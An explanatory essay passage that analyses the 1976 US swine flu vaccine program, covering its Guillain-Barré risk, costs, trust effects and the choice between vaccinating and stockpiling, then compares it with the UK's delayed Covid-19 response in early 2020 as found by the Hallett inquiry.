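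Most of the extra cases came within five weeks of vaccination, which was further evidence that the vaccine had caused them. Coincidental cases should have been spread fairly evenly over the following months.

Some researchers still doubted that the excess was real. Kurland, Wiederholt and colleagues (1985) subtitled their paper *Swine influenza vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome* "Epidemic or artifact?" Two reanalyses addressed the question. For the first, *An epidemiologic and clinical evaluation of Guillain-Barré syndrome*, Langmuir, Bregman and colleagues (1984) used summaries of about 1,300 reported cases that a court had ordered released. They could not confirm every diagnosis from these records, so they sorted patients by how much of the body was weak or paralysed. Among vaccinated people with extensive paralysis, cases rose and then tapered off, as expected after a single harmful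 exposure. Milder cases showed no such pattern, and the team concluded that many of them were unrelated to the vaccine.

The second, *Reassessment of the association between Guillain-Barré syndrome and receipt of swine influenza* (1991), by Safranek and colleagues, reexamined medical records from Michigan and Minnesota. Neurologists judged each case without knowing whether the patient had been vaccinated. They rejected 28 of 95 diagnoses, 30% of those in vaccinated patients and 29% of those in unvaccinated patients. If doctors had been too quick to diagnose GBS in vaccinated people, the rejection rate for that group should have been much higher. The researchers also asked hospitals for cases that CDC had missed and found six, three of them in vaccinated patients.

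| Study | Cases examined | Relative risk after vaccination | Extra cases per million vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schonberger and colleagues | 1,098, nationwide | 7.6 in Michigan and Minnesota | Just under 10 |
| Langmuir and colleagues | About 1,300 summaries, nationwide | 4.0 to 7.8, for extensive paralysis | 4.9 to 5.9 |
| Safranek and colleagues | 73 confirmed, in two states | 7.1 | 8.6 in Michigan, 9.7 in Minnesota |

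*Relative risk* is how many times more often vaccinated people developed GBS than they would have without the vaccine. Langmuir's range is wide because the estimate depends on the assumed background rate of GBS, and a higher rate leaves fewer cases to attribute to the vaccine. His estimate may also be too low if the vaccine caused some of the milder cases. The two-state study is the best evidence against the charge of biased diagnosis, but two states may not represent the country.

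In 2003 the Institute of Medicine's Immunization Safety Review committee concluded that the evidence favored a causal link between the 1976 vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome in adults. CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* gives the usual figure of about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which is at the upper end of estimates. Nobody has established how the vaccine caused the disorder.

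### Why some of the vaccine came back

The suspension also took away protection against ordinary flu. For elderly and chronically ill people, manufacturers had combined the swine flu vaccine with the one against the usual A/Victoria strain, so officials could not release one without the other. On 29 January 1977, A/Victoria broke out in a Miami nursing home.

Joseph Califano had been health secretary for little more than a week when he called a public meeting of experts on 7 February. On their advice, he released the combined vaccine for people at high risk and kept the swine-only vaccine suspended. Sencer and Millar remember him releasing a vaccine against A/Victoria alone, but Califano writes in his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's book that the A/Victoria vaccine existed only in combination with the swine flu vaccine.

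The experts estimated the risk of GBS from the vaccine at about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it at 1 in 2 million. The combined vaccine carried the same risk in February as in December, but by February there was a flu outbreak it could prevent, and for frail people flu was the greater danger. Fineberg makes the same point about the whole program in *Swine flu of 1976*, a 2009 interview in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, where he says that GBS would not have been "a blip on the screen" during a pandemic.

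In March Califano left the next season's vaccine to private manufacturers, and the program was over.

### Adding up the costs

The vaccine probably caused between 200 and 450 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Langmuir's team attributed 211 to 246 cases to it. CDC's rate gives nearly 400 cases if clinics vaccinated 40 million people, and up to 450 if they vaccinated 45 million, which is Sencer and Millar's figure for the number vaccinated.

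Estimates of the deaths are rougher. The experts' odds of 1 in 2 million imply about 20 deaths, while the Bulletin's interviewer mentions about 30. The higher number may include vaccinated patients whose GBS had another cause. According to *Simulation Study of the Effect of Influenza and Influenza Vaccination on Risk of Acquiring Guillain-Barré Syndrome*, about 4% of people with the disorder die within a year and 10% to 20% are permanently disabled. Those rates would mean 8 to 18 deaths and 20 to 90 permanent disabilities among 200 to 450 cases. But the rates are recent, and intensive care was probably less effective in 1976.

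The $137 million budget came to about $3.40 per person vaccinated. Sencer and Millar put the total at less than $500 million in 2006 prices. They complain that newspapers gave the cost as $1.9 billion, the size of a larger spending bill that included the program. Most of the money bought vaccine, and much of the vaccine was left over. The government's *Biweekly Status Report on the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1976) reported that nearly 110 million doses had been shipped by 30 November, more than twice the number of people vaccinated by the time the program stopped.

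But the $137 million leaves out what taxpayers spent on compensation for the injured and the government's legal costs, which the August law had moved from the manufacturers to the Treasury. Officials had not tried to estimate these costs in the spring, and lawyers' time would be paid for from other budgets in later years. Neustadt and Fineberg stopped collecting evidence in March 1978, probably too soon for a final figure.

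Any harm to other health work is even harder to determine. Some state officials feared from the start that the campaign would take staff away from measles and polio vaccination. Jonathan Fielding, the Massachusetts health commissioner, opposed the campaign partly for that reason. But these predictions do not show that fewer children received other vaccines.

The program also damaged careers. Califano decided to replace Sencer, who had run CDC for more than ten years, and the news leaked during the public meeting on 7 February. The two men talked by the wall in front of reporters, and many of those present thought Califano was firing him. Cooper also lost his post, because Califano wanted a new team with no connection to swine flu. Goldfield, the New Jersey epidemiologist, suffered for a public warning that proved right. He had told television reporters in April that mass vaccination was as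 dangerous as holding back, and colleagues who agreed with much of what he said never forgave him for saying it outside the profession.

The program also had real achievements. Clinics vaccinated more than 40 million people in ten weeks, twice as many as in any previous flu season. According to Sencer and Millar, vaccination also doubled among people at high risk. CDC had also built a surveillance center, staffed around the clock, which Sencer and Millar call the program's "Trojan horse". It could investigate a side effect too rare for any field trial to reveal. A trial with 5,000 volunteers would have had about a 5% chance of including one extra case of GBS. The center relied on an alert doctor and a persistent state official for the first warning, but without a national count nobody could have said whether the cases were more than coincidence.

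### Did the false alarm damage trust?

Many later accounts assume that the program turned Americans against vaccines. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* claims the program "put an irreparable dent in future public health initiatives". The article offers no survey data, and it wrongly says the vaccine contained live virus.

Neustadt and Fineberg, more cautiously, thought the effect on the general public was small and might even be positive, since millions of people may have heard of flu vaccination for the first time. They admitted that nobody had good information. Polls did show fewer people intending to be vaccinated after the Pittsburgh deaths, but by then many also had good reason to think that swine flu was not coming, so the drop does not necessarily mean they had lost faith in the people offering the vaccine.

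Later vaccination figures do not settle the matter either. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and the 1978–1979 Influenza Vaccine* (Hurwitz, Schonberger and colleagues, 1981) studied a season in which about 12.5 million adults were vaccinated. That figure is below the pre-1976 record of about 20 million people, but it comes from an ordinary year and leaves out children. Even a real decline could reflect fear of GBS in particular, or the lack of a national campaign, as much as distrust of the government.

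The evidence of harm is much stronger among people who followed health policy closely. Neustadt and Fineberg found that officials, journalists and medical researchers overwhelmingly remembered the program as a "fiasco" or a "disaster". A network science reporter told them that CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists regarded as above suspicion, and that they no longer saw it that way. The program's reputation then hurt a far more modest plan, the Carter administration's February 1978 request to Congress for $15 million to vaccinate elderly and chronically ill people against flu. Some members of the Senate health subcommittee scoffed at a proposal "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". A month later neither house's health subcommittee had approved the request, although the House panel was also waiting for an overdue report on liability.

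Despite the damage in 1976, the government again prepared a vaccine for the whole population when another swine flu virus began spreading in 2009. This time there was a pandemic. Researchers looked for GBS in three separate monitoring systems. *Influenza vaccine and Guillain-Barre syndrome* (2012), a commentary on their results, reports about one extra case per million people vaccinated, roughly a tenth of CDC's estimate for 1976.

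## Was the 1976 decision wrong on what was known?

Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that without "manifest danger" the all-out campaign was a mistake. Sencer and Millar, who had run it, wrote three decades later that the government had "wisely opted to put protection of the public first". All four accept that officials had reason to worry in March 1976, but the two pairs disagree about whether the evidence from Fort Dix justified vaccinating people or only making the vaccine.

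### The charge of deciding too much

In the *Foreword* to their book, Neustadt and Fineberg list seven faults in how the government reached its decision:

- Specialists were too confident in theories that rested on little evidence.
- Some of those involved already had agendas that the program happened to suit.
- Health professionals were too eager to make their political superiors do the right thing.
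- The government committed itself prematurely to more than it had to decide.
- Officials dealt with the uncertainties in a way that gave them no basis for reconsidering.
- Too few people questioned the scientific reasoning or asked whether the plan would work in practice.
- Officials gave too little thought to the press and to the long-term credibility of their institutions.

They clear Ford of playing party politics and accept that the program might be remembered as a "qualified success" because it vaccinated so many people.

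The faults that matter most for timing are committing too early and failing to prepare for second thoughts. Only the manufacturing decision faced a two-week deadline, and Neustadt and Fineberg argue in *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, that the government should have separated it from the decision to vaccinate. They also list the assumptions in Sencer's plan, including one dose per person, unparalleled public acceptance, three months to vaccinate everyone and no need for a liability law. By the end of August, children needed two doses, Congress had passed a liability law, and barely half of Americans intended to get the vaccine. But nobody had made these assumptions conditions for going ahead in March, so officials did not have to reconsider the whole plan when the assumptions failed.

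Reuel Stallones, a member of the advisory committee that met in March, described its logic to Neustadt and Fineberg as a table with four cells. A program was good for public health if it curbed a pandemic or if no pandemic came, and having neither was also good. Only a pandemic without a program did avoidable harm. This amounts to setting the cost of acting, *C*, at zero in the threshold *C*/(*C* + *H*), so any chance of a pandemic, however small, is enough to justify a program. Mathews, the health secretary, had reasoned similarly about an "unknown" probability.

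### The defense

Sencer and Millar argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact, because an unnecessary vaccination campaign has a limited cost, while the cost of a pandemic is "inestimable but astronomical".

The quiet spring that followed the January and February outbreak in one Army camp did not refute them, because it fitted a known pattern. As Hansen and Tickner explain, scientists had observed that a new flu strain typically appeared at low levels near the end of one season and returned in force the next. Edwin Kilbourne, the most insistent advocate of immediate vaccination, later defended his position in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, writing that his "unyielding" opposition to a stockpile rested on what science could offer in an unprecedented situation.

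Officials also had some reason to think the vaccine was safe. Doctors had used flu vaccines for years, and the military's version had long included a related strain without documented harm.

This is a good argument for doing something, but it does not show that the government had to do everything at once. Making and storing 150 million doses would also have been an overreaction if no pandemic came. Sencer and Millar themselves call the decision to begin vaccinating based on the Fort Dix outbreak "worthy of serious question and debate".

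### Fifteen experts give their odds

The advisory committee's members did not share their estimates of the odds in March. In April and May, fifteen scientists and epidemiologists gave theirs to a research team led by Stephen Schoenbaum, a physician. The team used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, so that no senior figure can dominate. Walter Dowdle, whose laboratory had identified the virus, reports the results in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006). The group put the chance of further swine flu outbreaks at 10%. If the virus did circulate, they expected an epidemic more like 1957 or 1968 than 1918.

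Unlike the committee, these experts considered spread and severity separately. Their figure implies that a pandemic was less likely than 10%, because a second outbreak might have died out as the first one did.

Sencer and Millar call this survey the most serious attempt to poll scientists on whether to continue. They date it to early autumn, perhaps because the results came out then. Neustadt and Fineberg, apparently describing the same survey, call it an academic exercise separate from the government's deliberations, and write that some participants resented having to put numbers on their judgement. According to Sencer and Millar, the main finding was that vaccination would be the best value if limited to people over 25. They point out that researchers now regard young children as a major source of spread, which makes that advice look doubtful.

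### Counting deaths

A rough calculation with illustrative inputs shows how much the odds matter. Suppose a pandemic would kill 100,000 Americans and vaccinating everyone beforehand would halve that number. Suppose also that vaccinating 200 million people would cause about 2,000 cases of GBS and 100 deaths. Let *p* be the chance of a pandemic in the coming winter.

Vaccinating everyone at once would save 50,000 × *p* lives on average and cause 100 deaths. It beats doing nothing if *p* is above 0.2%. At 2%, the low end of the committee's private estimates, it would save 1,000 lives on average.

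A stockpile is harder to beat, because it causes side effects only if a pandemic comes. Its weakness is delay. Let *f* be the fraction of the 50,000 lives that the government loses by waiting for the pandemic to appear before it vaccinates. Vaccinating at once then leads to fewer expected deaths than a stockpile if

50,000 × *p* × *f* > 100 × (1 − *p*)

The left side is the expected deaths from delay, and the right side is the expected deaths from vaccinating people against a pandemic that never arrives.

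| Chance of a pandemic | Net lives saved by vaccinating at once instead of doing nothing | Share of the benefit that waiting must forfeit before vaccinating at once beats a stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9,900 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 4,900 | 1.8% |
| 2% | 900 | 9.8% |
| 1% | 400 | 20% |
| 0.5% | 150 | 40% |
| 0.2% | 0 | Almost all of it |
| 0.1% | −50 | Even the whole benefit is not enough |

At 10%, a stockpile would have to work almost as well as early vaccination to be the better choice. At 2%, it could lose about a tenth of the benefit and still be better. Below about 0.2%, it is better no matter how slow it is.

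The assumed 100,000 deaths would make the pandemic somewhat worse than those of 1957 and 1968, which Hansen and Tickner say killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans, and far milder than that of 1918. The 2,000 cases of GBS follow CDC's rate of one per 100,000 people vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner's range of one in 100,000 to one in 200,000 could halve that number. The 100 deaths follow the estimate of one in 2 million that experts gave in February 1977. The least certain assumption is that vaccination would halve the death toll, because the pandemic never came and the vaccine was never tested against it.

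The answer depends heavily on the size of the pandemic. With a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 500,000 people, roughly the toll of 1918, vaccinating at once is better if waiting would lose more than about 2% of the benefit. If the pandemic would kill 33,000, as in 1968, that threshold rises to about 30%. The number of people who get vaccinated matters much less. If only 40 million do, the lives saved and the deaths from side effects both fall, and the thresholds barely change.

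### March and October

Waiting until the doses were ready to decide whether to use them would have caused no additional deaths, provided that planning for the clinics continued in the meantime. The calculation strongly supports making the vaccine in March, even at 2%, but not promising then to inject everyone in the autumn.

Vaccination began on 1 October, nearly eight months after the last known patient at Fort Dix entered hospital. The chance of a pandemic had clearly fallen by then, but how far depends on how easily a dangerous virus could have gone undetected for that long. If the chance was 10% in March, and a virus that was going to cause a pandemic had an even chance of producing no detectable outbreak by October, the chance of a pandemic would have fallen to about 5%. If such a virus had only a 1 in 20 chance of going undetected, it would have fallen to about 0.6%. Starting from 2%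 in March, the same assumptions give 1% and 0.1%.

An official could reasonably have put the chance in October between about 0.1% and 5%. At 5%, immediate vaccination beats a stockpile if waiting forfeits more than about 4% of the benefit. At 0.1%, vaccination should not begin at all.

The slow start of the 1918 pandemic was a reason to stay near the top of that range, but there were better reasons to go lower. The southern hemisphere had been through its winter without a reported outbreak. Dowdle writes that as early as April the Fort Dix outbreak "was beginning to look like an isolated event". That spring an editorial in *Nature* urged caution about both stockpiling and vaccination until the situation became clearer. A monkey study cited by Hansen and Tickner also suggested that the virus would cause only mild disease, which would make the expected benefit smaller even if the virus spread.

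On this evidence, the decision to make the vaccine was sound, but the decision to start vaccinating healthy adults in October is much harder to defend.

### What the calculation leaves out

The 100 deaths in the calculation rely on hindsight, because officials did not know that the vaccine could cause GBS until cases began to appear in November. If the vaccine kills nobody and waiting loses some of the benefit, vaccinating at once beats a stockpile at any probability. A stockpile must therefore have looked like an unnecessary risk to people who believed the vaccine was harmless.

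But the safety record could not show that the vaccine was harmless on the planned scale. No more than about 20 million Americans had been vaccinated in any earlier flu season. A vaccine that killed one person in 2 million would have caused about ten deaths among 20 million people, and probably nobody would have noticed. This was a good reason to share Alexander's reluctance to inject 200 million people. CDC had set up its surveillance to look for unknown side effects. Neustadt and Fineberg report that some public health professionals considered it a moral outrage to go ahead while expecting to find them. They don't make that criticism themselves, because the risk proved so small, but they fault CDC for not working out in advance what to tell people while it was still measuring the risk.

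Counting financial costs would weaken the case for mass vaccination if the chance of a pandemic was low. Hansen and Tickner report that more than 4,100 lawsuits followed the program and that the government paid $83 million in compensation. With legal and administrative expenses, the lawsuits probably cost about $100 million, as much as the health department had spent directly. State and local agencies spent an estimated $24 million more. The 1957 pandemic cost the country $7 billion in illness, deaths and lost production. If vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, a program costing about $225 million would pay for itself if the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 6%. Adjusting the 1957 figure for inflation might lower that threshold. A stockpile would have required much of the same spending on vaccine, but almost none on lawsuits.

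Neustadt and Fineberg put more weight on credibility. The most likely result was always a huge campaign with some side effects and no disease, and they found no sign that Sencer or his superiors had asked how this would affect CDC's reputation. If the loss of trust led people to disbelieve a correct CDC warning about the next disaster, some could die. Nobody can say how many, so the formula can't include these deaths, but the risk of them favors the stockpile.

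Most experts also thought the vaccine's protection lasted only about a year, so people vaccinated in October 1976 would have had little protection against a pandemic that arrived in the winter of 1977–78.

But counting only deaths leaves out most of the suffering a pandemic causes. According to Hansen and Tickner, about 45 million Americans caught flu in the 1957 pandemic and 50 million in the 1968 pandemic, and nearly all of them survived. Preventing half of those illnesses would have been a large benefit, even weighed against 2,000 cases of GBS.

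### Waiting for a second outbreak

Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that the government could have kept most of Sencer's plan by making the vaccine at once and preparing the clinics, but holding off on mass vaccination until a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. If Sencer feared that hostile budget officials or an election-year White House would block a later decision, an automatic trigger would have prevented that.

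They do not say how many cases the trigger should require. Sencer and Millar recall mistaken laboratory reports of swine flu in Washington, Boston, Virginia and Taiwan. Any of these could have set off a trigger that required only one or two cases. A trigger of several hundred confirmed cases would have prevented such false alarms, but it would have given the virus longer to spread.

Sencer's staff had rejected a stockpile because they thought vaccination would come too late. Some leading skeptics later told Neustadt and Fineberg that, with vaccine already stockpiled, they could have planned and finished vaccinating within two months of a new outbreak, but by then the claim could not be tested. The program vaccinated 6.4 million people in its best week. At that rate it would have reached about 55 million in two months, and reaching 200 million would have required more than three times that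 rate.

However, the program set that record without any visible epidemic. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that real danger makes people work faster, citing how quickly Congress passed the liability bill after the Legionnaires' deaths.

Even two months might be too slow, depending on R. Suppose that each round of infection takes three days and that the trigger is 100 people catching the virus in a single round. If R is 1.5, two months later about 330,000 people are catching it in each round, and about a million have caught it in all, fewer than 1% of Americans. If R is 2, the same arithmetic gives 100 million new infections in a single round. The virus would have run short of people to infect before then, and most of the harm would already have happened. A stockpile could therefore preserve much of the benefit if R is 1.5, but little if R is 2.

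The events of 1957 give some support to the staff's fears. Hansen and Tickner report that doctors had used only about a quarter of the vaccine when massive outbreaks began. But manufacturers that year could not start until the new virus appeared, whereas a stockpile would have been ready for use. Late detection is a more serious problem. At Fort Dix, an Army camp with a surveillance program for respiratory disease, CDC identified the virus three days after the last known patient had entered hospital. A similar delay elsewhere would have given a fast-spreading virus a head start of several weeks before vaccination could begin.

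The trigger would also not have shown how severe the disease would be. Neustadt and Fineberg accept that nobody could recognize another 1918 in advance, and they write that "somewhere in the world, some people have to die" first. They think an expanded version of Sencer's "minimum response" would also have served the country well, even if a second outbreak had come. Officials would have relied mainly on existing health services and told the public that they could not do more until they knew more.

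### Dates for thinking again

In June 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, recommended that the health department set key points for a formal reevaluation when it had to act on very limited scientific data. Neustadt and Fineberg report Sencer's reply that officials had already reevaluated the program three times in 1976: in June after the field trials, in July before Ford pressed Congress on liability, and in December when they suspended the program.

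Neustadt and Fineberg have some sympathy with Sencer but think that, at best, only the December review qualifies. A review has to compare new evidence with an earlier judgment, and in July Ford had no estimate from March to compare it with.

Neustadt and Fineberg suggested making experts state probabilities, because two people who give different numbers have to explain why. Without numbers, one expert may expect a mild pandemic while another thinks a pandemic unlikely but deadly, and both will vote for vaccination without discovering that they disagree. But doctors were expected to resist, since Sencer and Cooper had been proud of refusing to give odds. Neustadt and Fineberg also suggested asking, as Alexander did, what evidence would change the plan and how, and they wanted competent scientists from outside the close circle of flu experts to check the reasoning.

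In March 1976, for example, the department could have announced that the vaccine would stay in storage if no new outbreak had occurred by early September, after the Southern Hemisphere's winter. Such a rule would have made it easier for Ford to stop the program without seeming to admit a mistake. Sencer and Millar concede that launching the program as a presidential initiative made it harder to modify or end.

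### How contagious was the virus?

No one published an estimate of how easily the Fort Dix virus spread until three decades later. In *Transmissibility of Swine Flu at Fort Dix, 1976*, Lessler, Cummings and colleagues (2007) fitted epidemic models to the outbreak and estimated a reproduction number (R) of 1.2 (plausible range 1.1 to 1.4) and about 1.9 days between one infection and the next. At those values, infections double about once a week. The virus had passed from person to person at least six times in succession, but its R was at the lower end for human flu, and they judged that health authorities could have contained it.

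Outside the camp, R was probably lower still. revere (2009), a pseudonymous public health blogger, explains that even a weak virus could spread among the recruits, who were stressed, in close contact and largely without immunity. Civilians had less contact and more immunity. An epidemic cannot keep growing once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/R, which is 17% when R is 1.2 and 29% when it is 1.4. Roughly a quarter of Americans were over 50, and about nine in ten people of that age tested at Fort Dix had antibodies. If those antibodies protected them, existing immunity might have been enough to stop the virus. This argument is rough, because older people mix less with the young, so their immunity blocks fewer infections.

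Estimates for other new flu viruses also suggest that R was low outside the camp. *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza*, a 2014 review, found six estimates for viruses that had crossed from animals to people. Four were below 1, and the highest was the 1.2 from Fort Dix.

Officials in 1976 could not have known a figure that appeared in 2007, but they could have made a rough estimate that spring. The Army had finished most of its blood tests by March, and simple epidemic models were already decades old. The estimate might have been higher than the 2007 figure, because the Army then thought that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, compared with the 230 that Lessler and colleagues used. Even so, it would have given Ford more information than "unknown".

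A low R does not fully explain why the outbreak ended. Top and Russell (1977), in *Summary and speculation*, pointed to competition from the Victoria strain and the unusual conditions of basic training, but could not rule out that the virus spread poorly between people. Gaydos and colleagues still listed the question as unanswered in 2006. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus*, a 2011 review, favors the explanation that the virus ran out of recruits to infect. A low R in January also does not guarantee a low R in October. Lessler and colleagues warn that a crowded camp can keep a weak virus going long enough for it to adapt to people.

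### A false alarm, but which decision?

Hansen and Tickner count the program among their four genuine false positives but defend the officials. They argue that officials had virtually no way to foresee that the risk was not real, because the virus might have been spreading unnoticed at a low level until the next flu season.

That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the officials should have known that no pandemic was coming, but it does not answer Alexander, whose case for storing the vaccine did not depend on knowing this. Hansen and Tickner treat the program as a single decision, although they criticize how little attention the government gave to alternatives and dissent.

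Another of their cases suggests why the alternatives mattered. They found that American reluctance to permit food irradiation did consumers little harm, because better hygiene could also keep food safe. A stockpile could similarly have limited the damage in 1976. It would probably still have counted as a false positive, since the government would have bought millions of doses against a pandemic that never came, but it would have spared the healthy adults who developed GBS that autumn.

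## Early 2020: who waited, who moved, and what they knew

In 1976, American officials committed to mass vaccination when only manufacturing the vaccine was urgent. British ministers made the opposite mistake in February 2020, when they had strong reasons to prepare for a pandemic but did little.

Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry that can demand documents and private messages as well as testimony. On 20 November 2025 she published *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the inquiry's findings on how ministers made decisions. The findings cover the UK government, which set policy for England, and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes the response of all four governments as a repeated case of "too little, too late".

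### January and the lost month

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, called together the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the experts who advise ministers in a crisis, for a precautionary meeting on 22 January. Two days later Matt Hancock, the health secretary, chaired the government's emergency committee, COBRA, at its first meeting on the virus. Laboratories confirmed Britain's first two cases at the end of the month.

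According to the BBC, the UK Covid-19 inquiry concluded that the "serious and immediate threat" should have been clear in January 2020 and that urgent planning should have started then. In her statement on the day the *Module 2 Report* was published, the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, said scientists had by then learned that the virus was causing far more moderate and severe illness in China than official figures showed, and that it had spread to other countries. She is judging officials by what they could have known in January, so this is not outcome bias, although the decisive signs are easier to pick out afterwards.

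Little changed in February. On 3 February the prime minister, Boris Johnson, warned in a speech at Greenwich that fear of the new disease could cause needless economic damage. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, notes that neither COBRA nor the cabinet met during the mid-February school holiday, and that Johnson did not chair COBRA until 2 March. The inquiry found that he was too optimistic that the virus would come to nothing and was occupied with other priorities. Hancock repeatedly assured the cabinet that the country was well prepared.

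An undated government planning slide, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), sets out a "reasonable worst case" in which the virus infects 80% of the population and kills 1% of those infected, or 525,000 people. In the peak weeks, 17–20% of the workforce would be unable to work. Officials were still finalizing their advice on how to slow the spread. Planners use a worst case to decide what to prepare for, but it gives ministers no estimate of its likelihood. Ministers in 2020 found it easy to treat this unquantified risk as remote, whereas an unquantified risk had helped push Ford's government to act in 1976.

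Hallett calls February "a lost month". The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the global response for the WHO, had already used the phrase about much of the world in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), so Britain was far from alone. Without closing anything, the government could have used February to expand testing, work out what a lockdown would do to schools and poorer families, and decide how one would end. According to Hallett, none of the UK's four governments had made adequate plans for imposing a lockdown or lifting one.

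### From 5 March to the lockdown

When SAGE met on 5 March, some patients had no link to foreign travel, which suggested the virus was spreading within the country. *SAGE 13 minutes* (2020) nevertheless concluded that the UK was still in the "containment phase", in which officials try to stop an outbreak by finding and isolating each case. SAGE told the government to plan social measures "within 1 to 2 weeks". People with symptoms would isolate with their households, and about two weeks later elderly and ill people would start to keep apart from others.

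That timetable seemed reasonable because the experts thought the epidemic was growing more slowly than it was. In its minutes of 16 March, SAGE still estimated the doubling time at five to six days. At that rate infections grow about sixfold in two weeks. If they double every three days, which is closer to later estimates, they grow about 25-fold.

Containment had failed by 12 March. That day the government asked people with symptoms to stay at home for seven days and stopped routine testing outside hospitals. On 13 March SAGE realized there were more cases than it had thought, partly because its modellers were receiving data five to seven days late. The inquiry says the true number was several times the earlier estimate, and that merely slowing the spread now risked overwhelming the health service.

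The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* quotes a private message, sent shortly before the new measures, saying that Vallance supported "what will NEVER be discussed as Plan B". Under this plan the government would "move through the gears", adding restrictions until hospitals were safe. On 16 March Johnson advised people to avoid non-essential contact, work from home where possible, and isolate if anyone in their household had symptoms. Schools closed later that week, and on 20 March he ordered pubs and restaurants to close.

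On 22 March London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, warned Johnson in a private letter that shops were busy and people were ignoring the advice. The next evening Johnson told the country to stay at home, in a broadcast that 27 million people watched. People in England could go out only for a few purposes, such as buying necessities, getting medical care, exercising once a day, or doing work they could not do at home. The order became legally enforceable three days later.

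Ministers introduced the household measures on 16 March, eleven days after the SAGE meeting of 5 March and within the window the scientists had given. The charge that ministers lacked urgency is therefore much stronger for February than for the first half of March, when the scientists' advice was too slow.

Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, goes further. The BBC reports that he accuses the inquiry of covering up how wrong the experts were and claims they "advised us to do almost nothing". The minutes of 5 March contradict that wording, since SAGE had recommended several measures. But on 13 March SAGE agreed unanimously that completely suppressing the virus would lead to a second peak, which made harsh early measures look futile. Cummings also has a reputation to defend, since the inquiry describes him as a "destabilising influence", and he refused its offer to respond to its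 findings before publication.

### How delay led to a harsher remedy

Hallett says the governments "had no choice" but to lock down on 23 March, though only because of what they had earlier done and failed to do. She also finds that the lockdown might have been shorter, or "conceivably" unnecessary, if the measures of 16 March had come sooner. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* keeps her caution and says that lockdown "may have been avoided", but the broadcaster's first headline that day used the less cautious "could have been".

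The finding depends partly on how fast an epidemic shrinks. Suppose each round of infection takes five days and voluntary measures bring R down to 0.9. Infections then take about 33 days to halve. A lockdown that brings R down to 0.6 halves them in about a week. A country with few infections can accept the slower decline, but one whose hospitals are nearly full needs the lockdown even though voluntary measures are already reducing infections.

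Delay also took away the chance to find out whether the measures were working. If an infection takes nine days to appear in the figures, as in the earlier example, the effect of the 16 March advice would have begun to show on 25 March, two days after the government ordered the lockdown. Hallett says that earlier measures would at least have left time to see their effect on infections and social contact.

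Nobody knows whether voluntary measures would have brought R below 1. If they had reduced it only to 1.2, infections would have kept doubling every 19 days, and the government would eventually have had to do more. But it would have had weeks to prepare and could have watched the figures before deciding how much more was necessary.

Events that autumn give the inquiry's view some support. Scotland quickly imposed strict local restrictions, its cases grew more gradually, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that season. In England the government rejected a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in September and early October, then imposed a national lockdown on 5 November. The Welsh Government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" did not begin until 23 October. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the nations differ in population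 density and had different levels of infection when they acted. The autumn delays are stronger evidence against the excuse that ministers lacked information in the spring, because by autumn they had much better data and still acted late.

The government has not contested this history. As prime minister, Starmer (2025) relayed the findings to Parliament the day they appeared, and the formal response from the UK Government (2026) concentrates on Hallett's 19 recommendations. Published criticism since then has mostly concerned her claim that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England. The statistics regulator objected that the inquiry had presented that number with too much certainty. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary replied that the regulator was not questioning the inquiry's conclusions about when to lock down.

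### The reasons for waiting

Some officials feared that people would tire of restrictions and stop obeying them just as the epidemic peaked. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned of this at a press conference on 9 March. If people will put up with restrictions for only a limited time, starting too early wastes some of it. The argument therefore depends on how quickly people tire, and nobody had a good estimate of that.

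The idea, which became known as "behavioural fatigue", had little support among the government's own specialists. On 13 February, SAGE had decided to set up a behavioural science group, SPI-B (UK Covid-19 Inquiry hearing transcript, 2023). Robert West, a psychologist who served in the group, said that behavioural fatigue is not a recognized concept in behavioural science, according to *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’* (Wood, 2020). The Behavioural Insights Team, which also advised the government, has since said the idea conflicts with the science. But a witness statement from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) attributes the initial delay to it, and Johnson brought it up again in his evidence.

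Hallett found that several teams inside government were giving behavioural advice, and cited "behavioural fatigue" as an example of advice for which nobody was clearly accountable. The inquiry also concluded that the "Stay at Home" campaign was effective in persuading people to comply. This is some evidence against the fear of fatigue, but people who complied when hospitals were filling up might not have done so in early March, when very few Britons had died.

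The UK had also planned for a different disease, as its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. The strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from entering the country and spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and keeping services running until a vaccine arrived. It had no plan for ordering healthy people to stay at home. When the inquiry published its first report in July 2024, Hallett said that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and, according to the BBC's *What else did Baroness Hallett say?*, called the strategy outdated and untested. But having a flu plan does not fully explain the delay, because New Zealand had one too and dropped it in March 2020.

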